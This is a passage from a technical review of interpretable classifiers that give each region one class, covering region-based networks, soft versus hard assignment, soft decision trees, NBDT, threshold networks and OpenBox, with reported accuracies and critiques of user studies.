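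Aldroubi also proves that PUNNs can approximate any continuous assignment of class probabilities on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. He acknowledges that ordinary softmax networks can do this too. Softmax probabilities also form a partition of unity, but a PUNN adds the sequence of gates. If the gates are ordinary neural networks, the "explicit" class regions are not necessarily simple, because nothing restricts their shape or keeps each one in one piece.

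A region is simple only if its gate is simple, and Aldroubi tests some gates with a fixed geometric form, such as a ball defined by a centre and a radius. On a toy problem with one ring of points inside another, a spherical gate with four parameters reached 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a network with 1,218 parameters. For two interlocking half-circles, a shape with 24 parameters reached 98.6%, compared with 100% for the network. A reader can picture such a region from its parameters, but Aldroubi warns that the number of parameters flexible shapes need may grow rapidly with the number of dimensions.

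### Training soft and predicting hard

The gradient problem only affects training, so a model can use soft weights while it learns and hard assignment afterwards. Sapkota and Bhattarai propose this for their region-based classifier and describe the resulting drop in accuracy as insignificant.

Switching from soft to hard assignment can still cause many errors. In the example on the line, suppose A is the true class between −0.271 and 0.271 and B is the true class elsewhere. With s = 1, the soft classifier makes no errors. Hard assignment moves the boundaries to ±0.5, which misclassifies 23% of the inputs if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With s = 5, the soft and hard boundaries almost coincide, so the switch would make practically no difference. Training may increase the scale s, but nothing in Sapkota and Bhattarai's design guarantees that it becomes large enough.

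Researchers have studied this mismatch more closely in logic gate networks, where each unit combines two inputs with one of 16 logical operations, such as AND or OR. During training, a unit uses a softmax-weighted mixture of all 16. Afterwards it keeps only the operation with the largest weight. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this switch can reduce accuracy by about 3%. The drop was small on MNIST and similar datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it was larger for deeper networks. Almost half of the units in the standard network had not settled on an operation. That network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so some of the drop might have disappeared with more training.

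Their remedy is to make hard choices during training as well. The network adds random noise to the operations' scores and uses only the operation with the highest result, but computes the gradient as if it had used the soft mixture. Computing the gradient this way is called the *straight-through estimator*. Together with the noise, it reduced the loss from switching by 98%. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) instead hardens the network one layer at a time, so that later layers can adapt to the hardened ones. The loss from switching shrank as more layers were hardened during training. Either approach could in principle train a region-based classifier, which would then learn its centres under conditions closer to those of its final use.

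Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, points out that switching from the soft network to the hard one can also reduce the error, and that a small difference between the two does not make the hard one good. He proves that even the best possible soft network can turn into a hard network that is worse than the best available hard network by a fixed amount, however close to certain every unit is.

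Small uncertainties can matter because they accumulate. Suppose each unit in a chain of 69 has a weight of 99% on passing its input along and 1% on always returning one. If the input is zero, the soft chain returns 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.5, whereas the hard chain returns zero. In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, a unit's uncertainty had little relation to how much the error changed when he fixed its operation.

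A region-based classifier is easier to check because it makes only one such choice per input. If the largest weight exceeds 1/(1 + d), giving each region a single class cannot change the prediction for that input. One can count how many test inputs meet this condition and also compare the accuracy of the two rules directly.

The remaining objection is that labels hide mixed regions. Printing the class table beside each label may not solve this, because a table learned with soft weights does not necessarily describe the inputs in its region. Suppose all inputs lie at one of two centres a distance of 1 apart, and 70% of those at the first centre and 30% of those at the second belong to class A. With s fixed at 1, each centre has a weight of 0.73 for its own inputs and 0.27 for the others. To produce the correct probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the tables must contain 0.93 and 0.07 for class A.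 A reader could then take the first table to mean that 93% of the region's inputs belong to A, when only 70% do.

A safer method is to assign each training input to its best-matching region after training, then label each region with its most common class. For fixed regions, no other choice of labels classifies more training inputs correctly. One can then measure each region's accuracy on inputs that the model has not trained on. Sapkota and Bhattarai report these accuracies for CIFAR-10, along with the number of test images in each region, and in some regions the classes are badly mixed.

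A single accuracy figure for a region doesn't show how accuracy varies within it. A region that is 90% accurate may have all its errors near one border, in which case a label there is less reliable than one near the centre. The model already computes the soft weights to find the best match, so it can show the runner-up region and its weight next to the label.

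## Experiments with region-labelled networks

Sapkota and Bhattarai tested their region-based classifier on toy data with two features and on standard sets of small images. They plotted the decision boundary for the toy tests but reported accuracy for only one of them. They also reported accuracy on the image sets, but no plot of the decision boundary could cover every possible image.

### Toy problems in two dimensions

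In the first toy problem, a class can occupy several separate areas with curved borders. Sapkota and Bhattarai compared two classifiers on it. One has convex regions with centres placed directly in the plane. The other first bends the plane with an invertible network. They trained each classifier with 3, 7 and 13 regions, and for each version they plotted the classes under soft assignment, the classes under hard assignment with one label per region, and the regions.

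In the hard plots, every border between two classes is also a border between two regions. A reader can find the region that a data point belongs to and see which regions contain no points. Sapkota and Bhattarai note that one can simply remove the empty ones. Seeing where a class is split across several regions takes both the class plot and the region plot, because neighbouring regions with the same label merge into one block of colour in the class plot.

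The soft plots don't fit the region plot in this way, since their borders can cut through regions. But if the classifier predicts with the soft rule, the hard plot is wrong wherever the two rules give different classes.

Both designs can classify the toy data correctly, but the one with convex cells needs more regions. For example, the parabola y = x² needs only two centres after bending the plane suitably. Without bending, it takes ten straight segments joining points on the curve to stay within 0.01 of it between x = −1 and x = 1, and each segment has to be the border between a different pair of cells.

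Bending the plane with an invertible network reduces the number of regions needed, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole classifier simpler. The shape of the border is now in that network's parameters, which are no easier to read than any other network's. In two dimensions this hardly matters, because one can see the border in a plot.

Another toy problem, with two interlocking spirals, gives a rough measure of how much curved borders help. The classifier must enclose one spiral in a single region. Sapkota and Bhattarai report an accuracy of 72% for a straight border, 82.5% for a convex region and 100% for a connected region made with an invertible network. An ordinary network also reached 100%.

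They repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST with ten classifiers, one for each class. Convex regions reached 81.3%, an ordinary network about 87.8%, and the invertible design 89.8%. They warn that the invertible figure is not directly comparable because that network has a different architecture.

The same experiments included the gradient-penalty method, which performed about as well as ordinary networks. On MNIST, it scored 97.61% and the ordinary network 97.09% in the main results, but the appendix lists 97.09% for the gradient-penalty method and 97.67% for the ordinary network. It is unclear which figures are right, so these tests do not show that either method is better.

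### Adding and removing regions by hand

A list of regions can also be edited. Sapkota and Bhattarai demonstrate this on toy data with five clusters and three classes. They started with a five-region classifier that had trained badly and divided the data in the wrong places. They added a centre at (−1, −1) labelled violet, then another at (0, −1) labelled yellow. After further training, the classifier reached high accuracy. They then removed a yellow region that fitted the data poorly and trained again.

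The final classifier had six regions for five clusters. Five might have been enough, since an invertible network can give each cluster its own region if it bends the plane suitably. The first attempt therefore probably failed because training settled on a poor arrangement of regions, which the edits helped it escape.

Under hard assignment, adding a region moves only the inputs that match the new centre better than every old one. All other inputs keep their region and label. Removing a region affects only the inputs inside it, which move to their next-best match.

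Under soft assignment, a new region changes the prediction everywhere, but by a limited amount. If the new region has weight w for some input, the old weights all shrink by the factor 1 − w, and the prediction becomes

p′ = (1 − w)p + wP,

where p is the old prediction and P is the new region's row in the class table. For an input where w is 0.02, no class probability can change by more than 0.02.

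These limits apply only to the edit. The later training can move every centre and, if it also updates the invertible network, change the borders of every region. Sapkota and Bhattarai needed this training to reach high accuracy, so the demonstration as a whole was not a purely local repair.

They also expect the same mechanism to work in higher dimensions. The formulas carry over, but choosing where to put a centre is harder. In the toy problem, one can spot a cluster without a region on the plot and read off its coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its position can't be read off a plot. One could instead start a region at a misclassified image, using its position after the invertible network as the centre. Sapkota lists starting units from data points as an advantage of distances, but the region experiments don't test editing an image classifier this way.

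### A complete plot of the last step

The toy plots show the class of every input within their frame because those inputs have two dimensions. No flat plot can do this for images, but Sapkota and Bhattarai tried a design that nearly does for part of the model. A linear layer after the invertible network reduces its 3,072 outputs to two numbers, and the centres lie in the resulting plane.

The predicted class then depends on only two numbers, so a plot of the plane shows everything that happens after the reduction. Each region is still connected in the input space, because the invertible network's outputs that the linear layer maps into a convex cell form a convex set, which stays connected when mapped back to the input space.

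The plot doesn't show how the network maps an image to its point in the plane. Infinitely many inputs share each point, and two images that look nothing alike can lie close together. Reducing the data to two dimensions also lowers accuracy. Sapkota and Bhattarai found two dimensions workable for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they give no figures, and concluded that CIFAR-100 needs more.

### The cost of hard assignment on images

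For the main image tests, Sapkota and Bhattarai trained classifiers with 100 regions, or 500 for CIFAR-100. They put the regions on top of an invertible network and also on top of an ordinary one with the same layout. On MNIST they tried both a plain network, which ignores how the pixels are arranged, and an image network. All the models learned with soft assignment, and the hard figures come from the same trained models. The results below are percentages from the best of three runs, judged by soft accuracy:

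| Data | Invertible, soft | Invertible, hard | Ordinary, soft | Ordinary, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 96.68 | 96.77 | 97.55 | 97.54 |
| MNIST, image network | 98.87 | 98.78 | 99.40 | 99.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.58 | 88.49 | 90.38 | 88.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.45 | 84.23 | 85.93 | 85.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.58 | 51.85 | 50.74 | 50.39 |

The paper's main results give an accuracy of 89.49% for the invertible network on Fashion-MNIST with hard assignment. The run-by-run results give 88.49% for what appears to be the same run, and none of the three runs reaches 89.49%, so 89.49% is probably a misprint. If so, hard assignment lowered accuracy by 1.09 percentage points rather than 0.09.

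The largest drop in accuracy in the table is from 90.38% to 88.10%, for the ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST. Among all the runs that Sapkota and Bhattarai list, the largest drop is from 89.39% to 86.90%, for the invertible network on the same dataset. The test set has 10,000 images, so this larger drop means that errors rose from 1,061 to 1,310, or by almost a quarter.

All six Fashion-MNIST runs with 100 regions lost more than one point, and no run on the other datasets did. Sapkota and Bhattarai call the drop insignificant, which is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not for Fashion-MNIST. They do not explain the difference between the datasets.

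A version with only as many regions as classes lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points on Fashion-MNIST. The soft and hard rules always agree when each region belongs entirely to a different class, so some class tables must have mixed several classes or some regions must have shared a class.

The accuracies also show only the net effect of switching to hard assignment. On CIFAR-10, the best run got 22 more images wrong after the switch, but it could, for example, have corrected 100 images and spoiled 122. Counting the images on which the two rules disagree would measure directly how well the list of labelled regions describes the soft classifier, and would be easy to do with the same models.

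### The cost of the region design

Switching to hard assignment reduces accuracy much less than using a region-based classifier does. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy before hard assignment was 52.58% with regions and 56.91% with an ordinary two-layer classifier on the same type of invertible network. Hard assignment widened this gap to about five points.

Averaging the three runs of each image network gives the following percentages:

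| Network and classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, regions, soft | 98.7 | 89.4 | 83.9 | 51.9 |
| Invertible, regions, hard | 98.6 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 51.2 |
| Invertible, linear layer | 98.1 | 88.7 | 84.4 | 56.1 |
| Invertible, two layers | 98.2 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 56.4 |
| Ordinary, two layers | 98.8 | 90.4 | 85.9 | 52.8 |

The CIFAR-10 averages for the region classifier are less certain than the rest, because Sapkota and Bhattarai mark two of the three runs as subject to change.

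Labelled regions on an invertible network were less accurate than the ordinary two-layer model by 0.2 points on MNIST, 2.7 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. However, the ordinary network is a weak baseline. It has the same unusual layout as the invertible one, and its weights start under the same constraint, which is later removed. Its 85.9% on CIFAR-10 is well below the 93% or so that Sapkota reached with a 20-layer network in his later tests of distances.

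The most informative comparison is with the linear layer, which divides the output of the invertible network into one convex region per class, so each class is a single connected region in the input space. This makes it the simplest kind of region-labelled classifier. On CIFAR-100 it came within half a point of the two-layer classifier, so using connected regions with one class each did not lower accuracy much there, but the design with learned class tables did.

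A lack of flexibility cannot explain that result. For CIFAR-100, Sapkota and Bhattarai replaced the distances with linear scores. With 100 regions, the region classifier then computes the same scores as the linear layer, converts them to weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the regions' class probabilities. If each region gave a probability of 1 to a different class, the output would be exactly that of a linear softmax classifier. The region classifier can therefore make every prediction the linear one can, yet its average accuracy with 100 regions was 51.7%, compared with 56.1% for the linear classifier.

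Sapkota and Bhattarai blame poor optimisation, meaning that training failed to find the best parameters. This is plausible because training a linear softmax layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and blending learned class tables removes that guarantee. Overfitting is another possible explanation, and they say they are unsure whether the regions overfit high-dimensional data. Comparing training and test accuracy would help to decide between these explanations, but the results tables do not report them separately.

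Sapkota and Bhattarai conclude that using more regions than classes improves accuracy, but the gains were small and inconsistent. With soft assignment, the image networks' average accuracy rose by 0.44 points on MNIST and by less than 0.2 on the other three datasets. With hard assignment, ten regions did better than 100 on Fashion-MNIST (88.65% against 87.76%) and about equally well on CIFAR-10.

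In their abstract, Sapkota and Bhattarai claim that classifiers built from connected sets "do not pose any disadvantage over ordinary neural network classifiers", but in the limitations section they acknowledge that the region classifier performs poorly compared with the two-layer one. The abstract's claim is about right for MNIST but clearly wrong for CIFAR-100. It is also hard to say how the two classifiers would compare on larger images, since even the CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide. Sapkota and Bhattarai describe the datasets as "larger-scale" in one version of the abstract and, more accurately, as "small-scale" in the latest.

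### Which regions the CIFAR-10 classifier used

For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.23% accuracy under hard assignment, Sapkota and Bhattarai list every region that contains at least one test image. Only 18 of the 100 regions do. Eleven of them hold 9,750 of the 10,000 images, and the other seven hold the remaining 250.

The paper gives the number of correctly classified images and the percentage accuracy for each region, but the two do not always match. One bird region has 424 images and an accuracy of 86.56%, which implies 367 correct images, but the paper prints 366. Rounding errors appear to have removed the fractions from the printed numbers. The following table uses the percentages because they imply a total of 8,423 correct images, which matches the reported accuracy exactly. It also relies on the test set having 1,000 images of each class.

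| Class | Images in each region | Accuracy in each region (%) | Images of the class classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 953, 94 | 84.9, 81.9 | 886 |
| Automobile | 974, 3 | 93.5, 100 | 914 |
| Bird | 424, 412, 59 | 86.6, 82.8, 83.1 | 757 |
| Cat | 937, 67 | 69.8, 40.3 | 681 |
| Deer | 1,043 | 81.6 | 851 |
| Dog | 972, 13 | 74.6, 53.8 | 732 |
| Frog | 1,023 | 87.9 | 899 |
| Horse | 986, 9 | 88.7, 22.2 | 877 |
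| Ship | 1,002 | 91.5 | 917 |
| Truck | 1,024, 5 | 88.6, 40.0 | 909 |

Nine of the ten classes have one large region, and birds have two of similar size. The classifier is therefore close to having one region per class, which fits the small benefit of extra regions. The split among the birds may reflect two kinds of bird picture, but checking this would require looking at the images.

The region labels may not have come from the data. In all 18 regions, the last digit of the region's number is the number of its class. Region 33, for example, is a cat region, and cats are class 3. This pattern would be extremely unlikely if training had found the labels freely. Most likely, the class table started with ten regions assigned to each class, and training then used one to three of each class's ten. Sapkota and Bhattarai do not discuss this.

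Under hard assignment, deleting the 82 empty regions would not change the prediction for any test image, since each image would keep its best match. This would leave 18 regions, which are much easier to go through than 100. However, one should use the training images to choose which regions to delete, because the test set is meant to measure performance on new data. A new image could also fall into a region that was empty in every earlier check.

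Removing the seven small regions would shorten the list further. They contain 167 correctly classified images, so removing them could lower the accuracy by at most 1.67 points, to 82.56%. The loss would probably be smaller, because many of the 250 images would move to another region with the right label.

The accuracies in the small regions are unreliable because they are based on so few images. An accuracy of 100% in an automobile region means three images out of three, and 22% in a horse region means two out of nine. The cat region, with 67 images, is large enough to show a real problem. Its true accuracy is probably between about 30% and 50%, so the label "cat" is not trustworthy there. The paper does not list the classes of the 40 images in that region that are not cats, and dogs may outnumber cats.

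Labels like this one are a good reason to report accuracy by region, but the small regions account for only 83 of the classifier's 1,577 errors. Another 530 are in the large cat and dog regions, which are less accurate than the other large regions. The remaining errors, about 61% of the total, are in large regions that are at least 81% accurate. The region list therefore gives only a rough idea of which predictions to doubt.

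Accuracy within a region can also hide how many members of a class the model misses. The three bird regions are 83% to 87% accurate, but 243 of the 1,000 birds are in regions with other labels. To count these misses, a reader would need the number of images of each class in each region.

### Centres that look like noise

The network is invertible, so it can turn each centre back into an image. In separate tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with one classifier per class, Sapkota and Bhattarai displayed these images as a guide to what each classifier responds to most strongly. The method failed for the CIFAR-10 regions, whose centres they describe as noisy, dissimilar to the data and impossible to explain as images.

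The researchers compare the noisy centres of regions to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. The classifier can give a noisy centre a high probability of being a frog or a truck because the centre lies inside a region with that label. The region therefore contains much more than pictures of its class.

A classifier can predict well even if its centres do not resemble data. Suppose the invertible network maps all real images to the floor of a three-dimensional room, with one centre at (0, 0, 0) and another at (2, 0, 0). On the floor, the border between the two regions is the line x = 1. If both centres move up to a height of 10, every point on that line is still equally far from both, so the border stays where it was. Under hard assignment, every image therefore keeps its class, although both centres are now at least 10 units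 from every real image. With thousands of dimensions, the centres can move away from the data in many more directions without changing a prediction.

Sapkota and Bhattarai therefore show real images as well. For each region, they display the medoid and the example nearest to the centre, measuring distance both between the original pixels and between the invertible network's outputs. This gives up to four recognisable pictures per region. The output distances are more relevant because the classifier uses them to choose a region, whereas pixel distances depend heavily on things like background colour and the object's position.

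A few pictures can still give a false impression of a region. In the small cat region, 60% of the images are not cats, so a single picture may show a cat or one of the errors. Even a correct example does not show where the region ends, and that border determines the label of an unusual image. Images from near the border, including misclassified ones, would show this better. Sapkota and Bhattarai suggest something similar for future work, based on a method that presents typical examples together with images that those examples represent badly.

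The claim that region labels make a classifier easier to interpret rests on these plots and tables and on the judgement of Sapkota and Bhattarai. The main text reports no test in which other people used the regions to predict what the model would do or to find its mistakes, and it treats a comparison with other explanation methods as out of scope. A limited search found no independent replication of the experiments, and Sapkota's later work on distances does not repeat them. The code for the region classifiers is public, so other researchers could check the results.

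## One class per region in decision trees and ReLU networks

There is more evidence about hard assignment in decision trees. Several groups have trained trees with soft assignment and then given each leaf a single answer, and two of these groups asked people to use the resulting trees. ReLU networks are more difficult because a linear region can contain more than one class.

### Soft decision trees

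An ordinary decision tree sends each input down a single path. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, instead give every path a probability. At inner node i, an input x takes the right branch with probability

pᵢ = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ, and a larger β moves the branch probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A leaf's weight is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it, so the leaf weights sum to one. Each leaf also has a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input.

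The tree can predict from the row of the likeliest leaf or from a weighted average of all the rows. Frosst and Hinton found the average "marginally" more accurate, though they give no figures. They chose the likeliest leaf because its predictions are much easier to explain. In a full tree of depth 8, the path to one leaf passes through eight inner nodes, whereas the average depends on all 255.

Those eight nodes do not always explain why a leaf is the most likely one. Suppose the root sends 55% of the weight left and 45% right, the left node splits its share evenly between two leaves, and the right node sends 95% of its share to one leaf. Each leaf on the left then has a weight of 0.275, and the best leaf on the right has about 0.43. Following the more likely branch at every node leads to a leaf on the left, although the most likely leaf is on the right. If a leaf has more than half of the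 weight, following the more likely branches always reaches it, and its path is enough to prove that it is the most likely. Otherwise, a reader has to look at other branches too.

On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. Frosst and Hinton then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, which raised its accuracy to 96.76%, but it still made about four times as many errors as the network. Both tree accuracies were measured using only the most likely leaf for each input. As with the region-based classifier, dividing the inputs into regions lowered accuracy much more than the choice between soft and hard assignment did.

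### The cost of hardening a trained tree

The largest losses occur in reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions and learns from the resulting rewards. There, each leaf of the tree holds probabilities for actions instead of classes, and hardening the tree keeps only one action per leaf.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained soft trees on four tasks and then hardened them. Hardening barely changed the average reward for balancing a pole on a cart (500 before, 499.5 after). The reward fell from −32.0 to −36.4 for tracking wildfires, from 6.6 to 4.2 in a small StarCraft II battle, and from 97.9 to −88 for landing a spacecraft.

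Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, repeated this kind of conversion on five control tasks. They also trained trees that were hard from the start. Higher rewards are better:

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened afterwards | Tree trained hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 128 | 500 |
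| Swinging up a two-part arm | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

The two papers' results for the cart differ. Silva and colleagues report the best trees from a range of sizes, while Marton and colleagues average over five training runs, which may explain some of the difference.

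In both papers, hardening also changes what each node tests. A node in a soft tree tests a weighted sum of features, and the conversion keeps only one of them. For example, the test 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 1 becomes 0.6x₁ > 1, or x₁ > 1.67. An input with both features equal to 1 passes the first test and fails the second. Dropping features moves the border between two regions however sharp the branches already were. The rewards do not show how much of the loss comes from dropping features and how much from making the branches hard.

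Rewards can also make a small change in the tree look large, because a wrong action affects every situation that follows, whereas a wrong class affects only one prediction. A tree that differs from the original in a few important situations might drop the pole every time.

Marton and colleagues trained their trees with hard splits. Each node makes a yes-or-no choice during training, and the straight-through estimator supplies a gradient as if the choice were gradual. In the table, these trees roughly matched the soft trees on three tasks and beat them on the other two. Since hard trees could do the tasks about as well, most of the loss came from hardening the soft trees after training. An ordinary network still scored 241 on the spacecraft-landing task, far above any of the small trees.

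Recent designs try to reduce how much a tree changes when its soft splits are finally made hard. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, divide the input to each branch function by a temperature T, which they lower during training. Suppose a node's weighted sum is 0.05, just to the right of the border. At T = 1, the right branch gets a probability of 0.51, so rounding it to 1 adds 0.49. At T = 0.01, the probability is 0.993, so rounding adds only 0.007.

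Moayyedi and Yang then "freeze" the tree by replacing each branch function with a yes-or-no test that has the same weights, and each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class. This produces an *oblique* decision tree, one whose tests use weighted sums of features. A penalty during training pushes many weights towards zero, which shortens the tests without a separate step to discard features.

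They also remove leaves that no input can reach. If one test requires x₁ + x₂ > 5 and a later test on the same path requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, no input can satisfy both, so every leaf beyond the second test is empty. Linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, can detect such contradictions. A contradiction is stronger evidence than there was for the 82 empty regions in the CIFAR-10 classifier, because a new image could still have fallen into one of those regions.

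*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) starts training by sending each input to its best few leaves, for example four, and gradually lowers this number. In the last phase, each input goes to one leaf, and only the contents of the leaves continue to change. These leaves predict numbers, but the same procedure would help with class tables. A table learned with soft weights may not describe the inputs in its own region, and the last phase fits each leaf to the inputs it will receive. For part of the training, each leaf also receives inputs for which it is the second choice, so that its training includes examples from just across its border.

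### Trees on top of image networks

A tree that tests raw pixels is a poor image classifier. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) keeps an ordinary image network and replaces only its last layer with a tree. Each class gets exactly one leaf, so the class tables contain only ones and zeros.

Wan and colleagues build the tree from the weights of an ordinary network's last layer, which has one row per class. Each row becomes the weights of a leaf. They repeatedly group similar rows and give each parent node the average of the rows below it. At each node, the input's features produce a score for each child, and a softmax turns the scores into branch probabilities.

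They compare two rules, which they call hard and soft inference. The hard rule follows the more likely branch at each node, and the soft rule picks the most likely leaf. Both use one leaf and one class, so both are hard assignment in the sense used here. The soft rule can recover from a mistake near the top of the tree if a later decision on another path is much more certain, as in the example with the 55% branch.

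The hard rule, which follows a single path of yes-or-no decisions, is the most readable version, but Wan and colleagues found it less accurate than the soft rule. With the soft rule, the tree reached 77.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.92% for an ordinary network with the same layout.

These results depend on further training with the tree in place. When the training objective had no term for the tree's own predictions, the soft rule reached only 61.93% accuracy on CIFAR-100. With that term, the tree came within 0.15 points of the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and within about 0.6 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

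The tree shows only the decisions made after the image network has processed the image. A path such as "animal, mammal, cat" shows the order of those decisions but not which pixels make an image count as an animal. The names of the groups are guesses. Wan and colleagues take them from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, by finding the most specific category that includes every class below a node. They acknowledge that the network may have grouped the classes by something WordNet doesn't list, such as a shared background.

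### Tests with people

Silva and colleagues surveyed 15 people online about policies for balancing the pole. Each participant received a hardened tree, a hardened list of rules and a small neural network with simplified weights. They worked out by hand which action each policy would choose in five situations. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret and use.

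The paper reports ratings and times but not how many actions the participants predicted correctly, which would have been the most direct measure of understanding. The comparison also favored the network, since participants did not receive the full version and said they would have given up if they had.

Wan and colleagues ran larger surveys about CIFAR-10 images, though they mostly report the number of responses rather than people. In one survey, respondents saw explanations for three predictions and had to pick out the wrong one. Some saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction, along with class probabilities. Others saw all of the tree's decisions except the final one. Of the 600 responses for each method, 87 were correct with saliency maps and 237 with the tree.

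Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But if every respondent chose one of the three images, guessing would give about 200 correct responses out of 600. People using the tree did only a little better than guessing, and people using saliency maps did much worse. The result is stronger evidence that saliency maps mislead people than that trees help them. Part of the problem was the hidden final decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

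In another survey, people classified very blurred images without help and got 27.2% right. In a follow-up survey that also showed the predictions of the tree and the ordinary network, each with its explanation, 42.5% of responses were right. Wan and colleagues chose images on which the two models disagreed. Each model was right on 30% of them, and both were wrong on the rest. Yet 52% of responses matched the tree's prediction and only 28% matched the network's.

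Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but respondents preferred the tree's answers even though those answers were no more likely to be right. A third survey used images on which both models gave the same prediction and asked which explanation came from the more trustworthy expert. Of the 374 respondents who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree, and the share rose to 73.5% for wrong predictions. An explanation that makes people trust wrong answers more could be harmful, so these preferences are weak evidence that the tree is easier to understand.

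None of these tests compares soft regions with labelled ones. The trees differed from the networks in many ways, including their size and the type of explanation. To test region labels directly, researchers could show two groups of people the same trained regions, giving one group the labels and the other the full class tables. They could then count how often each group predicts the model's output and finds the model's mistakes.

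Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Its tests showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava, and had no rule for finding the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tests had suggested it would. Retraining with random positions fixed the problem. They found a real fault by reading a short list of tests, though this is only one case and they had built the system themselves.

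### Threshold units give exact labels

Decision trees assign one label to each region by design. Some neural networks also have exactly one label per region, without any hardening. A *threshold unit* returns 1 if w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Huchette and colleagues trace this unit to work by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943.

Each threshold unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat border, and its output is constant on each side. In any piece of the space that no border crosses, every first-layer unit has a fixed output. Later layers, however many there are, depend only on those outputs, so the predicted class is also constant within that piece.

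Two threshold units can solve the earlier XOR problem. With s = x + y, one unit switches on when s is above −1 and the other when s is above 1, and the network predicts the positive class if the first output minus the second is above ½. The units divide the plane into three bands, which are negative, positive and negative in order of increasing s. Every border between classes is also a border between regions, unlike in the ReLU network for the same problem.

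Melnik and Pollack (1999) developed the Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm, which computes the edges of a threshold network's decision regions from the network's weights and the limits of the input space. It finds where the borders of the hidden units meet, then checks which of the resulting corners and edges lie on the decision boundary. It discards borders with the same prediction on both sides, so the result can be much simpler than the full set of pieces formed by the hidden units.

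One of their networks had two inputs and 80 hidden units, and learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. Eighty lines can divide a plane into up to 3,241 pieces, but the algorithm shows a single many-sided shape close to the circle, which a reader can understand quickly. It also shows extra decision regions at least 50 units away, where the network had no training data. Testing the network on points near the circle would not have revealed these regions.

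Another network predicted whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the next month. It was right on more than 80% of its training data, but the algorithm found 28 decision regions, most of them tiny, in the part of the input space that contained the data. Melnik and Pollack conclude that the network had probably enclosed individual data points in their own regions instead of learning a general pattern. The list of regions was useful for finding this even though it wasn't short.

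The method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The borders of 100 threshold units can divide the input space into up to 5,051 pieces in two dimensions, 166,751 in three and about 4.1 million in four. The algorithm does not list every piece, but it must go through the points where the borders meet, and Melnik and Pollack say that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even in four dimensions, they had to describe a region by its projections and the box that encloses it.

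Training used smooth sigmoid units because threshold units have the same gradient problem as hard assignment, but the algorithm then treated the trained units as threshold units. This can change the network's predictions. Suppose a network has one hidden unit σ(x) and predicts the positive class when the unit's output is above 0.9. The sigmoid version changes class at x = 2.2, but the threshold version changes at x = 0. The extracted regions are therefore exact for the threshold version but only approximate for the sigmoid network that was trained.

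### ReLU units need a formula per region

Replacing threshold units with ReLUs lets the output vary within a region. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, x), and predicts the positive class when its score, h − 1, is above zero. It has two linear regions, one on either side of x = 0. On the left, the score is always −1, so the label "negative" is correct everywhere. On the right, the score is x − 1, which is negative below x = 1 and positive above it, so no single label is correct for the whole region.

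Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, keep the regions but describe each one with its own formula. Their method is called OpenBox. For a given input, it records which ReLUs are active. With that set of active units, a network with one hidden layer computes

scores = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying this out gives

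scores = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂).

This is a linear classifier, and it applies to every input with the same active units. More layers add matrices to the product, but the result is still linear. The same calculation gives the region's borders, because the condition for each unit to be active or inactive is a linear inequality in x.

OpenBox finds regions by running through the training examples rather than searching the whole input space. It stores a new classifier whenever an example produces a new combination of active units. If a later input falls in a region with no stored classifier, one can compute it then. The description is exact for every input, unlike a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

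Chu and colleagues found that small two-class networks had far fewer regions than possible on-off combinations of their hidden units. A network with two inputs and 22 hidden units has about 4.2 million possible combinations, but the 20,000 training points produced only 266. Some of these regions contained a single class. The decision boundary crossed others in straight pieces, which together formed the whole boundary.

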